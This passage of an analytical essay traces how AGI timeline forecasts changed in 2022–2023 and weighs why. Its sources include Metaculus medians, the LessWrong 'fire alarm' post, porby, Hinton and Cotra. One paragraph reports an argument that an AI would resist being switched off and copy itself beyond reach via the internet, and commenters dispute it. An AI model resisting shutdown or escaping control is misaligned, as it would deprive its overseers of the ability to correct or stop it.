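| August to November 2020 | 2032 or 2033 | Commenters on Leong's post; Astral Codex Ten |
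| October 2021 | 2047 | A commenter on Leong's post |
| Before the fall in April 2022 | 2042 | Leong; The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | Astral Codex Ten |
| 19 April 2022, about 2 p.m. | November 2032 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 19 April 2022, 4:42 p.m. | 14 June 2032 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
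| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 3 July 2022 | 21 March 2029 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |

The sources sometimes differ by about a year. Two commenters put the low point of 2020 at 2032, while Alexander gave 2033. Such differences are probably nothing to worry about. On 19 April the median moved by about five months in less than three hours, so two people who checked on the same day could accurately report different years.

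The April fall looks less dramatic beside the readings from 2020. By 21 April the crowd had returned to about the date it gave in the second half of 2020, reversing a drift of some fifteen years towards later dates. Only from June onwards did it give dates clearly earlier than any before. So somebody who takes the April fall as strong evidence that AGI was near also has to explain why the same crowd had moved its date so much later during 2021. Greg Colbourn, commenting on Leong's post, wondered whether forecasters had pushed the date back because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4, then brought it forward because they regarded PaLM as its equivalent. That's a reasonable guess, but nobody in the discussion tested it. Another possible explanation is that the first readings came from very few people. According to The Decoder, only about 20 had entered a forecast in early 2020, and in a crowd of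 that size a few new forecasters can move the median by years.

The Metaculus dates moved earlier twice that spring, by about ten years in the first three weeks of April and by about three years between 21 April and 19 June. DeepMind announced Gato during the second period. The table has no readings between those two dates, so it doesn't show how much of the three-year shift was due to Gato, though forecasters were already arguing on 20 May about how strongly the site had reacted to it.

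### The full-AGI question, and both dates since 2022

The full-AGI median fell even further. It was mid-2057 in the spring of 2022, according to The Decoder, 2040 on 31 October 2022, according to Hadshar, and October 2031 in the spring of 2023, again according to The Decoder. It therefore fell by about seventeen years in the first few months and by another eight or nine over the following winter, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

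This drop is harder to connect with the four systems. In March 2023, commenters on Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) discussed a plot of the full-AGI forecasts over time, which had moved later throughout 2021 and then dropped steeply. One of them thought the turning point came around December 2021 and asked what could have caused it, since Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato all appeared afterwards. Another replied that the data were too noisy to pick out a month. Some forecasts made in early 2022 gave later dates than those made at the end of 2021. If the turn did come in December, some of the revision that people credit to the spring's results had already begun.

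The same discussion shows the risk of extrapolating a forecast. A straight line through all the full-AGI predictions fell by 5.5 years a year and would have met the present on 9 October 2025. A line through only the predictions from 2022 onwards fell by 16 years a year and met the present on 31 October 2023. Both dates have passed, and in October 2026 the median prediction was still four years away.

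Both series continue in later copies of the two Metaculus question pages, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020).

| Date of reading | Weak-AI median | Full-AGI median | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022, before the fall | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
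| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Between spring 2023 and the end of 2024 | October 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| About the start of 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | Metaculus; Metaculus |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

These sources also disagree slightly. In March 2023, Leong put weak AI "a little over two years" away, or about mid-2025, and full AGI about ten years away.

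In July 2026, after nearly four years of new systems, the weak-AI median was almost exactly where it had been in October 2022, though in between it had been as early as January 2026. It has since moved about a year earlier. The full-AGI date kept moving after 2022, but most of that movement was over by the spring of 2023.

The medians are less precise than they look. In October 2026 Metaculus put the middle half of the weak-AI distribution between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The first date had already passed without the question resolving, so some of the forecasts in the aggregate must have been out of date. Metaculus also asks how long after the first weak AI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and the median answer was 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the expected date of the first general AI. Medians don't have to add up,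 and the full-AGI question includes a test of physical assembly that a superintelligence might not have attempted. But 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for full AGI, and the simplest explanation is that different people were answering.

### New forecasters or changed minds

On the day of Leong's post, Basil Halperin pointed out that the median could have fallen because existing forecasters had moved to earlier dates or because new forecasters with earlier dates had joined. As a rough measure of the second, he noted that the number of forecasters had risen 25% in a month, from 284 to 354. Another commenter counted about 60 arrivals in the previous few days, which would mean that most of the newcomers joined just as the new papers were attracting attention.

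A hypothetical crowd of ten shows how far new forecasters alone can move the combined forecast. For simplicity, each person gives one date and all the dates count equally.

| | Dates in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 2028, 2031, 2034, 2036, 2041, 2043, 2048, 2055, 2065, 2080 | 2042 |
| Three newcomers join | 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2034, 2036, 2041, 2043, 2048, 2055, 2065, 2080 | 2036 |
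| Nobody joins and two people change their minds | 2028, 2031, 2034, 2036, 2036, 2036, 2048, 2055, 2065, 2080 | 2036 |

In the second row, the newcomers chose 2027, 2029 and 2030. The median falls by six years, although none of the original ten has learned anything or changed a forecast. It would have fallen just as far if the newcomers had all chosen 2035, because the median depends only on how many people are on each side of it. In the third row, the people at 2041 and 2043 have both moved to 2036, and the median falls by the same six years, although the other eight have not changed their forecasts.

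New arrivals alone could have moved the median from 2042 to 2036 if all 70 of them chose dates before 2036 and 38% of the 284 existing forecasters already expected weak AI by then. The median of 354 forecasts is at about the 177th, so 107 of the existing forecasters would have had to be on the early side along with the 70 newcomers. That share is plausible, since half of a smaller crowd in 2020 had expected weak AI by 2032 or 2033.

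The whole fall is harder to explain this way. If 30% of the original forecasters already had dates of 2032 or earlier, about 114 newcomers, all with early dates, would have been needed to bring the median down to 2032. But the community prediction gives recent forecasts more weight, so newcomers have more influence than in this calculation. Users at the time estimated that a substantial change required roughly as many new forecasts as the square root of the number of forecasters, which is only 17 for a crowd of 284.

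Halperin added that on a real-money prediction market, both explanations would be equally informative. A new trader who wants to move the price has to buy shares from somebody, and an existing trader who thinks the newcomer is wrong can profit by taking the other side. On Metaculus, an existing forecaster can't do much about a wave of newcomers, and if she leaves her own forecast unchanged, it gradually loses weight.

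Some of the newcomers may have known the field well and had no reason to enter a forecast before. But people who are excited by an announcement are more likely to go and forecast the arrival of AI than people who aren't, so the newcomers were probably more impressed than the average reader. The commenter who counted the 60 arrivals, writing as AllAmericanBreakfast, said he didn't know whether they represented a thoughtful response to the papers or "panic and following the crowd". Forecasters had no money at stake, and an early date could also show which group they belonged to.

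Some evidence suggests that more experienced forecasters moved too. In July 2020 Metaculus opened a side question, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), on the date top forecasters would give, two years later, for the first AGI. It must refer to the weak-AI question, since the wording is the same and the full-AGI question did not exist yet. The 81 people who answered it had a median of May 2035 when it closed on 26 April 2022. On 1 July, the top forecasters' date was June 2030. The whole crowd's date that week was about March 2029, so the forecasters with the best records expected AGI only a little later than everybody else. This counts against the idea that newcomers with no record made the date earlier while the regulars kept their forecasts unchanged. However, the top forecasters may have held early dates all along, or some of them may have only just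 joined the weak-AI question.

The weak-AI question had 747 forecasters by the spring of 2023, according to The Decoder, and about 1,800 by October 2026. At most 38% of those 747 had joined before the rise of April 2022. Comparing earlier and later dates in the series therefore mostly means comparing different people, rather than following one group as its opinion changed.

A tournament that closed its forecasts on 31 October 2022 shows how much a forecast depends on who makes it. The Forecasting Research Institute had invited experts and superforecasters, generalists chosen for their unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments. Hadshar reports that one question combined tests from both Metaculus questions, which made it harder than the weak one and easier than the full one. That day, the Metaculus forecast was 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the full one. The superforecasters'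 median for the combined question was 2060, and the median of nine AI specialists was 2046. There is little evidence on whether superforecasters do well at long-range questions about technology, so they may have been wrong. But if a few dozen of them had joined Metaculus that April instead of the people who did, its forecast might have moved later after the same four systems were released.

### "Death with Dignity" and the worry about a cascade

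Along with news of the new systems, AI forecasters in early April were reading *MIRI Announces New "Death With Dignity" Strategy*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had just published on LessWrong. Yudkowsky was a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of keeping advanced AI under control, but that people should still try to improve the odds of survival, however slim, because it would be a more dignified way to die. His pessimism was serious, though the title was partly an April Fools' joke.

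Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus also read LessWrong. A LessWrong debate between Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive, had already moved a related Metaculus question by a few percentage points. Alexander therefore worried in Astral Codex Ten about an "information cascade", in which people revise their opinions because others have revised theirs, and each revision looks like further evidence to the next person. A hundred people may end up agreeing because of what one or two of them knew. Alexander described his own community as insular and Yudkowsky as convincing, and admitted to being "kind of panicky" himself. He asked whether a rise in panic could move forecasts and said he didn't know, but he didn't claim that a cascade had happened.

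Yudkowsky's post gives no date for AGI, and its main claims are not about timing. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, summarises him as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed because nobody has a workable plan for aligning AI, that we should maximise the odds of survival, and that the way to do so is to adopt the attitude he calls dying with dignity. Alexander also thought that the post contained nothing new about timelines and that people reacted to its emotional framing. Yudkowsky does assume that dangerous AI will arrive before anyone has learned to control it, but that could be true whether it arrives in 2030 or in 2060.

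Yudkowsky had avoided giving dates elsewhere too. In a passage quoted in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), he called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and conceded only that his behaviour seemed to imply a median "well before 2050". The Metaculus median was already 2042, so his view of timelines gave forecasters no reason to move to 2032.

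So if the post did move the median, it must have done so less directly. Frightened readers may have gone to Metaculus for the first time, or may have read the announcements about PaLM and DALL-E 2 more pessimistically. LessWrong users were alarmed that week. In *It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), a user argued from several new papers that there was a better than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. The user withdrew the call for an alarm on 10 April and apologised for it.

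The timing can't separate the two causes, because the post, the papers and the fall in the median all came within about two weeks. If panic had been the main cause, the date would probably have recovered as people calmed down. Instead, it moved earlier again after Gato and was earlier still at the end of the year. This is only weak evidence against a cascade, because forecasters who entered a date in a panic may never have come back to correct it, and new systems kept appearing.

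Forecasters can also influence each other in a way that is harder to notice. Some deliberately move towards the community prediction, which is sensible because a crowd is usually more accurate than one person. Suppose everyone in the invented crowd of thirteen moves halfway towards the median of 2036. The person at 2080 moves to 2058 and the person at 2028 moves to 2032. The median stays at 2036, but the forecasts are now much closer together, so a shift that began with three newcomers would look like a consensus of all thirteen.

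### Gato and the wording of the question

In the comments on Jotto999's post, the forecaster David Johnston wrote that his date on the weak-AI question had been 2034 when the community's was 2042, and that he moved it to 2026 on the news of Gato. He also said that he deferred to the community to some extent.

His earlier doubt had little to do with what AI would be able to do. The question requires a single system that can both handle language and play a video game, and Johnston thought that this combination might never become an exciting area of research. Developers might build excellent language models and excellent game players for years before anyone put the two together. The date on which the question resolves is therefore the later of two dates:

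resolution date = the later of (date when the abilities exist, date when someone combines them)

Gato did both kinds of task with one network, and so it removed most of his doubt about the second date.

A hypothetical example shows how this can produce a fall as large as his. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the separate abilities will exist by 2026. She gives a 40% chance that someone will have combined them by then, and spreads the other 60% evenly over the following 48 years. Her probability reaches 50% after eight of those years, so her median is 2034. If Gato then convinces her that someone will combine the abilities as soon as they exist, her median moves eight years earlier, to 2026, although her forecast for the separate abilities hasn't changed.

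That is a good reason to revise a forecast on this question, but a poor reason to expect AGI itself eight years sooner. A company that wanted an AI to do office work or scientific research would not need to teach it Montezuma's Revenge, and the chance that somebody would do so anyway has little to do with how close such an AI is. Gato was also evidence about AI itself, since it showed that one small network could hold hundreds of skills. Johnston's account shows only that a forecaster could change their estimate a lot because of Gato without relying on that evidence. We don't know how many others reasoned as he did.

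Forecasters also disagreed over whether Metaculus had reacted too late. Yudkowsky had mocked forecasters for moving in "excruciatingly predictable" directions and wrote that he had not changed his own view. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecast AI timelines, agreed that they should have moved earlier, because Gato "just put together components that were already published in the last few years". If so, Gato mattered to the question mainly because somebody had now combined those components. Johnston could reply that he had never doubted the components. Kokotajlo's criticism still applies if forecasters should have expected someone to try the combination soon, but it's hard to say how obvious that was beforehand. Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had published no forecasts on such questions, so nobody could check whether he had been ahead of other forecasters.

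Ryan Carey had warned about the criteria a month before Gato, in the highest-rated comment under Leong's post. He wrote that the question asked for one system to do four tasks that were "already almost solved", and that a system that did so would still not be able to automate all human work. Leong had described the median as a date for "the first AGI". He accepted in a footnote that the criteria were not quite what people usually mean by the term, but thought that an AI that met them would surely have immense implications anyway. Carey's point is stronger, because if the four tasks were nearly solved, a forecaster could expect a single system to manage them within a few years and still think that an AI able to do most human work was decades away.

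The weak-AI question was still open in October 2026, four and a half years after Carey called its tasks almost solved. Johnston's median forecast was 2026, which was nearly over by then. The last part of each task may have been harder than it looked, which would explain some of the delay. But the delay is also consistent with a possibility Johnston had set aside in May 2022, that developers would become able to meet the criteria well before any of them bothered to build and demonstrate a system that did.

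## The view that the results called for much shorter timelines

Some readers of the April announcements thought that even Metaculus forecasts were moving too slowly. One of them, a LessWrong user called Not Relevant, warned that the median forecast might take months to catch up with the news. Around 8 April, in *It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*, this user put the chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years at more than 30%. The user wanted leaders of the effective altruism (EA) movement to convince AI experts of the danger, and then to get restrictions on the use of compute.

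The first version went further. According to a reply to the fire-alarm post that preserves its wording, it said that AGI was probably two to five years away and that a "fast takeoff" had probably begun. That term usually means AI that improves itself faster and faster. When readers objected that this was not happening, the author agreed that the term was wrong and changed the title. The remaining forecast was less unusual than it sounds. One reader noticed that forecasters on Metaculus's weak-AI question already gave about a 25% chance before April 2029, when the seven years would end, although passing that question's four tests is far from being extremely dangerous.

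### The argument for an alarm

The post's evidence was a week's worth of papers. The copy in Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) links to the announcements of PaLM and DALL-E 2, and to one tweet each by the robotics researchers Andy Zeng and Karol Hausman. The author thought that these results together had supplied most of the parts of a more general machine.

To show which parts, the author told readers to think about EfficientZero, a game-playing program from 2021. It learns to predict where each possible move will lead, and searches through those predictions for a good move. The predictions are strings of numbers that describe the state of the game. The author then asked readers to imagine the same design with language in place of the numbers, and to consider which of the necessary pieces "hasn't been shown to basically work in the last week".

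A household robot built like this might predict, in words, that opening a drawer will reveal a sponge, compare that with its other options, and choose. It would need everyday knowledge, which PaLM had to a fair degree, and a link between words and pictures, which DALL-E 2 had. It would also need to turn words into movements, which Google was attempting with SayCan, a system in which a language model plans a robot's actions. Matching these parts to the papers is partly guesswork, because the author declined to spell the argument out and called it "a bit of an infohazard", meaning information that is dangerous to spread.

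One reader of the fire-alarm post objected to that secrecy, replying that if the danger was so close, everyone working on it needed to know the evidence. The author conceded to another reader that the post was meant only to bring together people who had already reached the same conclusion, not to convince doubters. Because the evidence was kept secret, anyone who shortened their timeline after reading the post was mostly trusting a stranger's judgement.

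#### Why the rest looked like engineering

The author did not expect the parts to work together immediately, but put the chance of success above 30% given about five years of research by many teams and some creativity.

The whole forecast also had a probability of "more than 30%", which leaves very little room for any other step to fail. If joining the parts has a 35% chance of success, and the resulting system then has an 80% chance of becoming dangerous in time, the total probability is only 28%.

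A more serious difficulty is that a list of the abilities AI already has doesn't show how many it lacks. Suppose that in April 2022 AI still lacked five necessary abilities, and that each had an 80% chance of arriving within seven years, independently of the others. The chance of all five arriving in time would be 33%, close to the author's figure. If ten were missing, it would be 11%. PaLM's jokes and DALL-E 2's paintings, though impressive, don't show which number is closer to the truth. The author could fairly answer that the abilities are not independent, because a larger model tends to improve at many things at once. In that case the number matters less, but someone still has to show that scale improves the missing abilities as well as the existing ones.

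One commenter pointed out that GPT-3, despite its larger size, was not significantly better than GPT-2 at arithmetic with numbers of a length the model had not seen before. The commenter thought this reflected a limit on the kind of procedure such networks can learn, and noted that DeepMind's programmers had hand-written the search procedure of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, instead of leaving the network to learn it. The commenter was "pretty confident" that larger models alone would not lead to AGI, but had no idea how hard the limit would be to remove, since few researchers had tried, and thought a single paper might do it. This was roughly the state of the evidence in April 2022, when the models had known gaps and nobody had a good way to estimate how long closing them would take.

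Another reader accepted that PaLM pointed to faster progress in language but doubted that this progress would carry over to the many kinds of work that have little training data. This reader put the chance of AGI within ten years below 10%.

The author's best reply came a few days later, in a discussion of a bet that Barnett and Besiroglu (2022) had offered against the post in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. The author said that a dangerous AI might never learn to drive a car or unload a dishwasher, because those tasks need excellent video processing and physical control. It might need only outstanding ability at software engineering, used in pursuit of a goal, and an understanding of the world not much better than that of current models. This shortens the list of missing abilities considerably and makes the robotics results, half of the original evidence, much less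 relevant.

#### Scale and danger

The forecast also relied on more compute. The author expected the assembled parts to be about as capable as a dog, except in their ability to move around. Nobody could say what would happen after cheaper chips and higher spending by laboratories increased scale another thousandfold.

The schedule was reasonable. On Cotra's 2020 assumptions, the affordable amount of training grows tenfold about every two and a half years, so a thousandfold increase takes seven or eight years, near the end of the author's window. The argument is weaker on the effects of that increase, because nobody can be confident that it will make a dog-like system dangerous if its effects can't be predicted.

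The author argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, and that a program with internet access could copy itself out of reach. The author expected some laboratory to build such a system without a reliable off-switch, because most AI researchers didn't believe AGI was coming and so hadn't thought about the problem. Commenters objected that existing systems showed no such tendency, since AlphaZero doesn't resist being switched off and a language model only predicts text. Others answered that a program that learns how its environment works, as EfficientZero does, could also learn what interrupts it. This dispute is about whether advanced AI would be safe, and it doesn't bear on when such AI will arrive.

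Another objection to the author's argument was that the timing of the results could exaggerate the pace of progress. A commenter pointed out that laboratories tend to release results in clusters, often before the major AI conferences, so four striking results in a week may represent a year of work rather than a sudden acceleration. Another user looked for a conference deadline that would explain the timing and didn't find a clear one, though submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, were about to open.

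### What the author took back

On 10 April the author withdrew the call for an alarm. In a note at the top of the post, the author described it as "rash and ill-conceived" and without clear goals, and explained that it had been an attempt to express exasperation at the news.

Two criticisms seem to have mattered most. One commenter feared that a successful alarm would mainly produce hasty policy, with badly aimed bans and a shift of power from researchers to government agencies that effective altruists did not control. A forecaster complained that the author had named no specific event that could prove the prediction wrong, and so could claim to have been "basically correct" whatever happened. The author accepted this criticism but said the two of them still disagreed about the probabilities.

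The author still stood by the probability of roughly human-level AGI, so Marginal Revolution went too far in reporting that the author had "retracted the argument". The only changes were to the advice and to one claim: the author was no longer sure that an AGI built in this way would quickly improve itself into something far more powerful. The author added in a comment that, if anything, AGI being so straightforward to build might be a reason to doubt that superintelligence would soon follow.

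The author also believed that the news had shortened timelines "broadly across the ML [machine learning] world". There is little evidence of this. In a survey of researchers that AI Impacts published later in 2022, the median forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 2059, only two years earlier than in its 2016 survey. A commenter who had expected a much larger change posted the result under the fire-alarm post and admitted to being mostly wrong. The researchers may have reacted too slowly, but the large revisions of 2022 came from a fairly small group of people who already thought a great deal about AGI.

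Three years later, another commenter on the post concluded that it had been right and its critics wrong, partly because people who bet against it had lost. Even if the post was right, the outcome can't show whether it was sensible to infer 30% from PaLM, DALL-E 2 and two robotics results in April 2022.

### porby's case for a date near 2030

In September 2022, a LessWrong user called porby published a fuller argument, *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, with a median forecast of about 2030. The post explains how the parts of its argument fit together, and the argument does not depend on one week's news.

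porby began with how much simple designs can already do. GPT-3, PaLM and Gato are all transformers, networks that repeat the same few operations layer after layer. Nobody programmed them with rules of grammar or a method for working out how many rolls a baker has left. Yet PaLM solved more than half of a set of school mathematics problems, and Gato used the same basic design to stack blocks. If so little design produces so much ability, the remaining abilities may not need much design either.

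The obvious reply is that the simple network relied on complex training data. A commenter on the fire-alarm post had already made this point about the April systems, saying that they seemed to be "borrowing" intelligence from people and were unlikely to gain skills that people had not demonstrated many times. Gato fits this description well because it learned almost everything by imitating specialist programs. But an AI that could do everything people have demonstrated would already do most of the intellectual work people can do, which weakens this as an objection to AGI. The objection is stronger for work that leaves few records. Millions of pages show how to solve a school mathematics problem, but very few show the months of false starts behind a research project.

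porby also argued that the field was immature, so researchers should expect to find large improvements without much effort. Chinchilla, which came from correcting one mistaken rule about the size of models, is a good example, and so are the abilities that a little further training brought out in a smaller version of PaLM.

But the field's immaturity makes every forecast less certain, including those with short timelines. Researchers don't yet know which of the remaining problems are hard, and they tend to find the easiest improvements first. A laboratory can correct its ratio of text to parameters only once, and Chinchilla's success doesn't show that another mistake of the same size remained. So immaturity is a better reason to widen the range of dates, with more probability on the 2020s, than to choose a particular median.

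The next part of the case was that hardware had plenty of room to improve. Few forecasters disagreed, since Cotra had assumed that the price of compute could fall by a factor of a million. The question is whether it could improve enough by 2030. PaLM's training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At Cotra's combined rate for hardware, spending and algorithms, about two and a half times a year, eight more years would give

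2.5 × 10^24 × 2.5^8 ≈ 4 × 10^27 FLOP

That is still below 10^28 FLOP, the median of Cotra's lowest anchor, to which she gave a weight of only 5%. The comparison with AGI is loose because her forecasts were for TAI, but it shows that hardware alone can't justify a median of 2030. Somebody who accepts that date must also believe that AGI needs much less training compute than Cotra thought, or that algorithms will improve much faster, and the support for those beliefs has to come from porby's points about simple designs and an immature field.

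A commenter on the fire-alarm post argued that TAI may not require a network the size of a whole brain, because people can lose large pieces of their brains and remain generally intelligent. This is reasonable but makes little difference to the forecast date. Halving the network's size would cut training compute by roughly a factor of four, because a smaller network also needs less data, and on Cotra's figures that would bring TAI less than two years closer.

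#### Being surprised again and again

porby's last argument was about the forecasters themselves: people whom AI progress repeatedly surprises should change their priors, the expectations they start from, and not just shorten their timelines a little after each surprise. There is a simple principle behind this. A forecaster's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later:

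estimate today = average of her possible estimates tomorrow

If a forecaster expects that seeing next year's systems will lead her to move her date for transformative AI five years earlier on average, she has a reason to move it now.

The forecasts of the same commenter, who worked in machine learning, show the pattern. About fifteen years earlier, the commenter had expected AGI in 60 to 90 years, based mainly on studying the brain. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, reduced that to 40 to 60 years, and GPT-2 reduced it to 15 to 30 in 2019. By April 2022, after the success of the scaling laws, the estimate was mostly 6 to 12 years. The midpoints of these ranges put AGI in the 2080s, then the 2060s, the early 2040s, and about 2031. The commenter wrote that the latest systems were no surprise and only confirmed the shorter view, which is how someone who had followed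 porby's advice should react.

Three moves in the same direction are not much evidence of a bias, though. A well-calibrated forecaster whose date was equally likely to move either way each time would still move it earlier three times in a row one time in eight. People also remember startling breakthroughs more easily than long periods when little happened. The Metaculus crowd had moved its weak-AI date later by about fifteen years between late 2020 and late 2021, so anyone who followed it would have had an equally good reason to expect the date to keep moving later. porby's advice relies on a record of past surprises, which has to include the disappointments for the advice to be sound.

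### Geoffrey Hinton and the jokes

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the method used to train all of the 2022 systems, is the best-known researcher to name one of them as a reason for changing his mind. He left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In a radio report carried by KUAC (2023), he attributed his new alarm to a Google chatbot that seemed to understand a joke he told it, and to realising that AI able to outperform people was much closer than he had thought. The chatbot was PaLM. Its ability to explain why a joke was funny "shocked me", he told Lazarus, a journalist at the *Spectator*.

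DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes Geoffrey Hinton's old estimate for AI more intelligent than people as "30 to 50 years or even longer". His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, sometimes given with a warning that he was uncertain. Counted from 2023, the range moved from 2053–2073 to 2028–2043, a much larger change than the ten-year drop in the Metaculus median in April 2022.

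Hinton had used jokes as a test for years, and had told people that it would be a long time before AI could explain them. PaLM's success contradicted this prediction, which gave him a better reason for his view than simply being impressed. He had also made up the joke himself, so PaLM could not have read an explanation of it. The test arguably measures something important, too. One commenter on the fire-alarm post argued that many jokes involve someone who is mistaken about the world, so a system that explains them must be able to represent what another person believes.

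PaLM could even recognise that a joke had no punchline. In an example from Vice's *Google Is Teaching AI to Explain Your Jokes to You*, Google's researchers gave it a joke that asks for the difference between a zebra and an umbrella and answers that one is a striped animal and the other keeps off the rain. PaLM called this an "anti-joke" and explained that the listener expects a funny answer but gets an obvious one.

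But a machine can pass a test because the test required less ability than its inventor thought. Many people once thought that beating the world chess champion would require general intelligence, but the computer that did it in 1997 worked mostly by searching through enormous numbers of moves and could do nothing else. Explaining jokes is a much broader skill than chess, so it deserves more weight, but we can still infer little from it about whether a system can plan a project or learn from its own mistakes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, argues more broadly in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* that Hinton is wrong about some of the science, though right about what is at stake.

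PaLM was also only part of Hinton's reason. In an interview broadcast by OPB, he listed the jokes among "several ingredients" and described another at greater length. For about fifty years he had assumed that AI would improve as it became more like the brain, but he came to suspect that digital networks already learned better than brains. Many copies of one network can train on different data and then combine what they have learned, which people can do only slowly, by talking. The more brain-like learning methods he tried had worked in small networks but fell behind as the networks grew.

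He dated this change of view to the beginning of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and about nine months after Google announced PaLM. His testimony supports the claim that PaLM could reasonably surprise an expert, but most of the 25-year revision can't be credited to it. Anyone who heard only about the jokes in April 2022 had a much weaker case for revising their forecast by that much.

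## The view that progress was on trend and called for a moderate revision

In August 2022, two years after her report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast for TAI from about 2050 to 2040. Metaculus users had also moved their weak-AI date ten years earlier, in three weeks of April. Cotra described her revision as a collection of fairly gradual changes. She said she wrote the post because a couple of people had asked for her views and it seemed a good time to take stock, not because she had sharply changed her mind.

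| Chance of TAI by | 2020 forecast | August 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 8% | 15% |
| 2036 | about 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | | 50% |
| 2050 | 47% | 60% |

She more than doubled her probability of TAI by 2036, but her probability that it would not arrive by 2050 fell only from 53% to 40%. Her cumulative probability now reached 10% by about 2026 and 60% by about 2050, compared with about 2032 and 2064 in her 2020 forecast.

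Stein-Perlman (2022) shared Cotra's revised forecast on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader worried that the title might suggest Cotra thought the world was safe until 2040, and wanted it to mention the 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030.

Other readers found the shape of the new forecast odd. Cotra gave TAI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 but added only five points for the next four years, then twenty for the next six. Her probability rose by almost four points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only one a year after that. She replied that the numbers would probably shift if she reflected more, but that a slower rise after 2040 made some sense. Spending on the largest training runs was growing fast from a low base. By the 2040s or 2050s developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle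 to keep increasing it, so each further year would add less to the probability of TAI. Another reader accepted this but pointed out that uncertainty about when the slowdown would come should smooth the curve.

### Seven reasons for an earlier date

On Cotra's 2020 assumptions, the amount of training a rich project can afford grows tenfold about every two and a half years, so roughly

years until TAI is affordable ≈ 2.5 × log₁₀(training needed / training affordable now)

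Her date can therefore move earlier if TAI needs less training than she thought, if developers can already afford more, or if the amount they can afford grows faster, which would reduce the 2.5. She gave seven reasons, roughly in order of importance.

| Reason | What led her to it |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research would be transformative enough | Further thought |
| The first transformative systems may not need training on long tasks | Further thought |
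| A scaled-up language model might be enough | Further thought |
| Investment and AI tools would speed up research | Further thought |
| AI had kept improving with scale | Results from 2020 to 2022 |
| Some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected | Results of 2022 |
| Compute in 2020 was cheaper than she had estimated | Correction of an old figure |

#### A lower bar

In 2020 Cotra had imagined a transformative model as one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. Such a model would in effect add a huge number of scientists, and their work would make technology advance explosively. This matched the standard of tenfold growth she had described to Filan.

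By 2022 she thought that a model able to do most of the work of AI research would be enough to be transformative, because it would soon lead to an AI scientist. If human researchers needed another ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made their field advance ten times as fast would cut that to one year. Automating one field should also be easier than automating all of them, so the first transformative model could be smaller and cheaper to train.

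Part of her revision therefore comes from forecasting an easier event. This matters little if she is right that the harder event would follow almost at once, but one reader doubted that it would. AI researchers also need computers for their experiments, and this reader thought that the recent records on MMLU and MATH (a set of competition mathematics problems) had come mostly from using a lot of compute with fairly simple methods. If half of the ten years is spent waiting for experiments to run, AI researchers that work ten times as fast cut the other five years to six months, but the total is still five and a half years.

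Another reader accepted that AI could search through small changes to a network's design or training procedure, but doubted that such changes would add up to an explosion or that the same kind of search would find a fundamentally better way of learning. Cotra's lower bar is a reasonable refinement of her view, though it depends on a claim about the speed of research that nothing released in spring 2022 had tested.

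#### Learning new skills

Cotra had thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills quickly, as people do. To teach it this, developers might have to make it master thousands of complex skills from scratch, such as a hard video game or an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. Each skill would be a single data point and might take hours to learn. This had raised her median estimate of the effective horizon to several hours of the model's own time.

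She had seen little evidence since 2020 that such training had become cheaper. Language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, but people can do this too, almost instantly. A bilingual person who sees two English sentences with their French translations knows to translate the next one, so a model that does the same has solved only a very short learning problem.

EfficientZero, the game-playing program that the LessWrong fire-alarm post had used as its template, did not persuade Cotra either. It took about two hours per game to learn facts such as that a paddle moves left and right. She thought a person would see this in 15 to 60 seconds. A reader called the comparison unfair because a person already has years of experience with things moving left and right.

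She also described what would have changed her mind, such as a model that trains on several video games and then learns to play a new one decently within a few hours. Gato came close to being a test of this, but it could not learn new tasks from its prompt.

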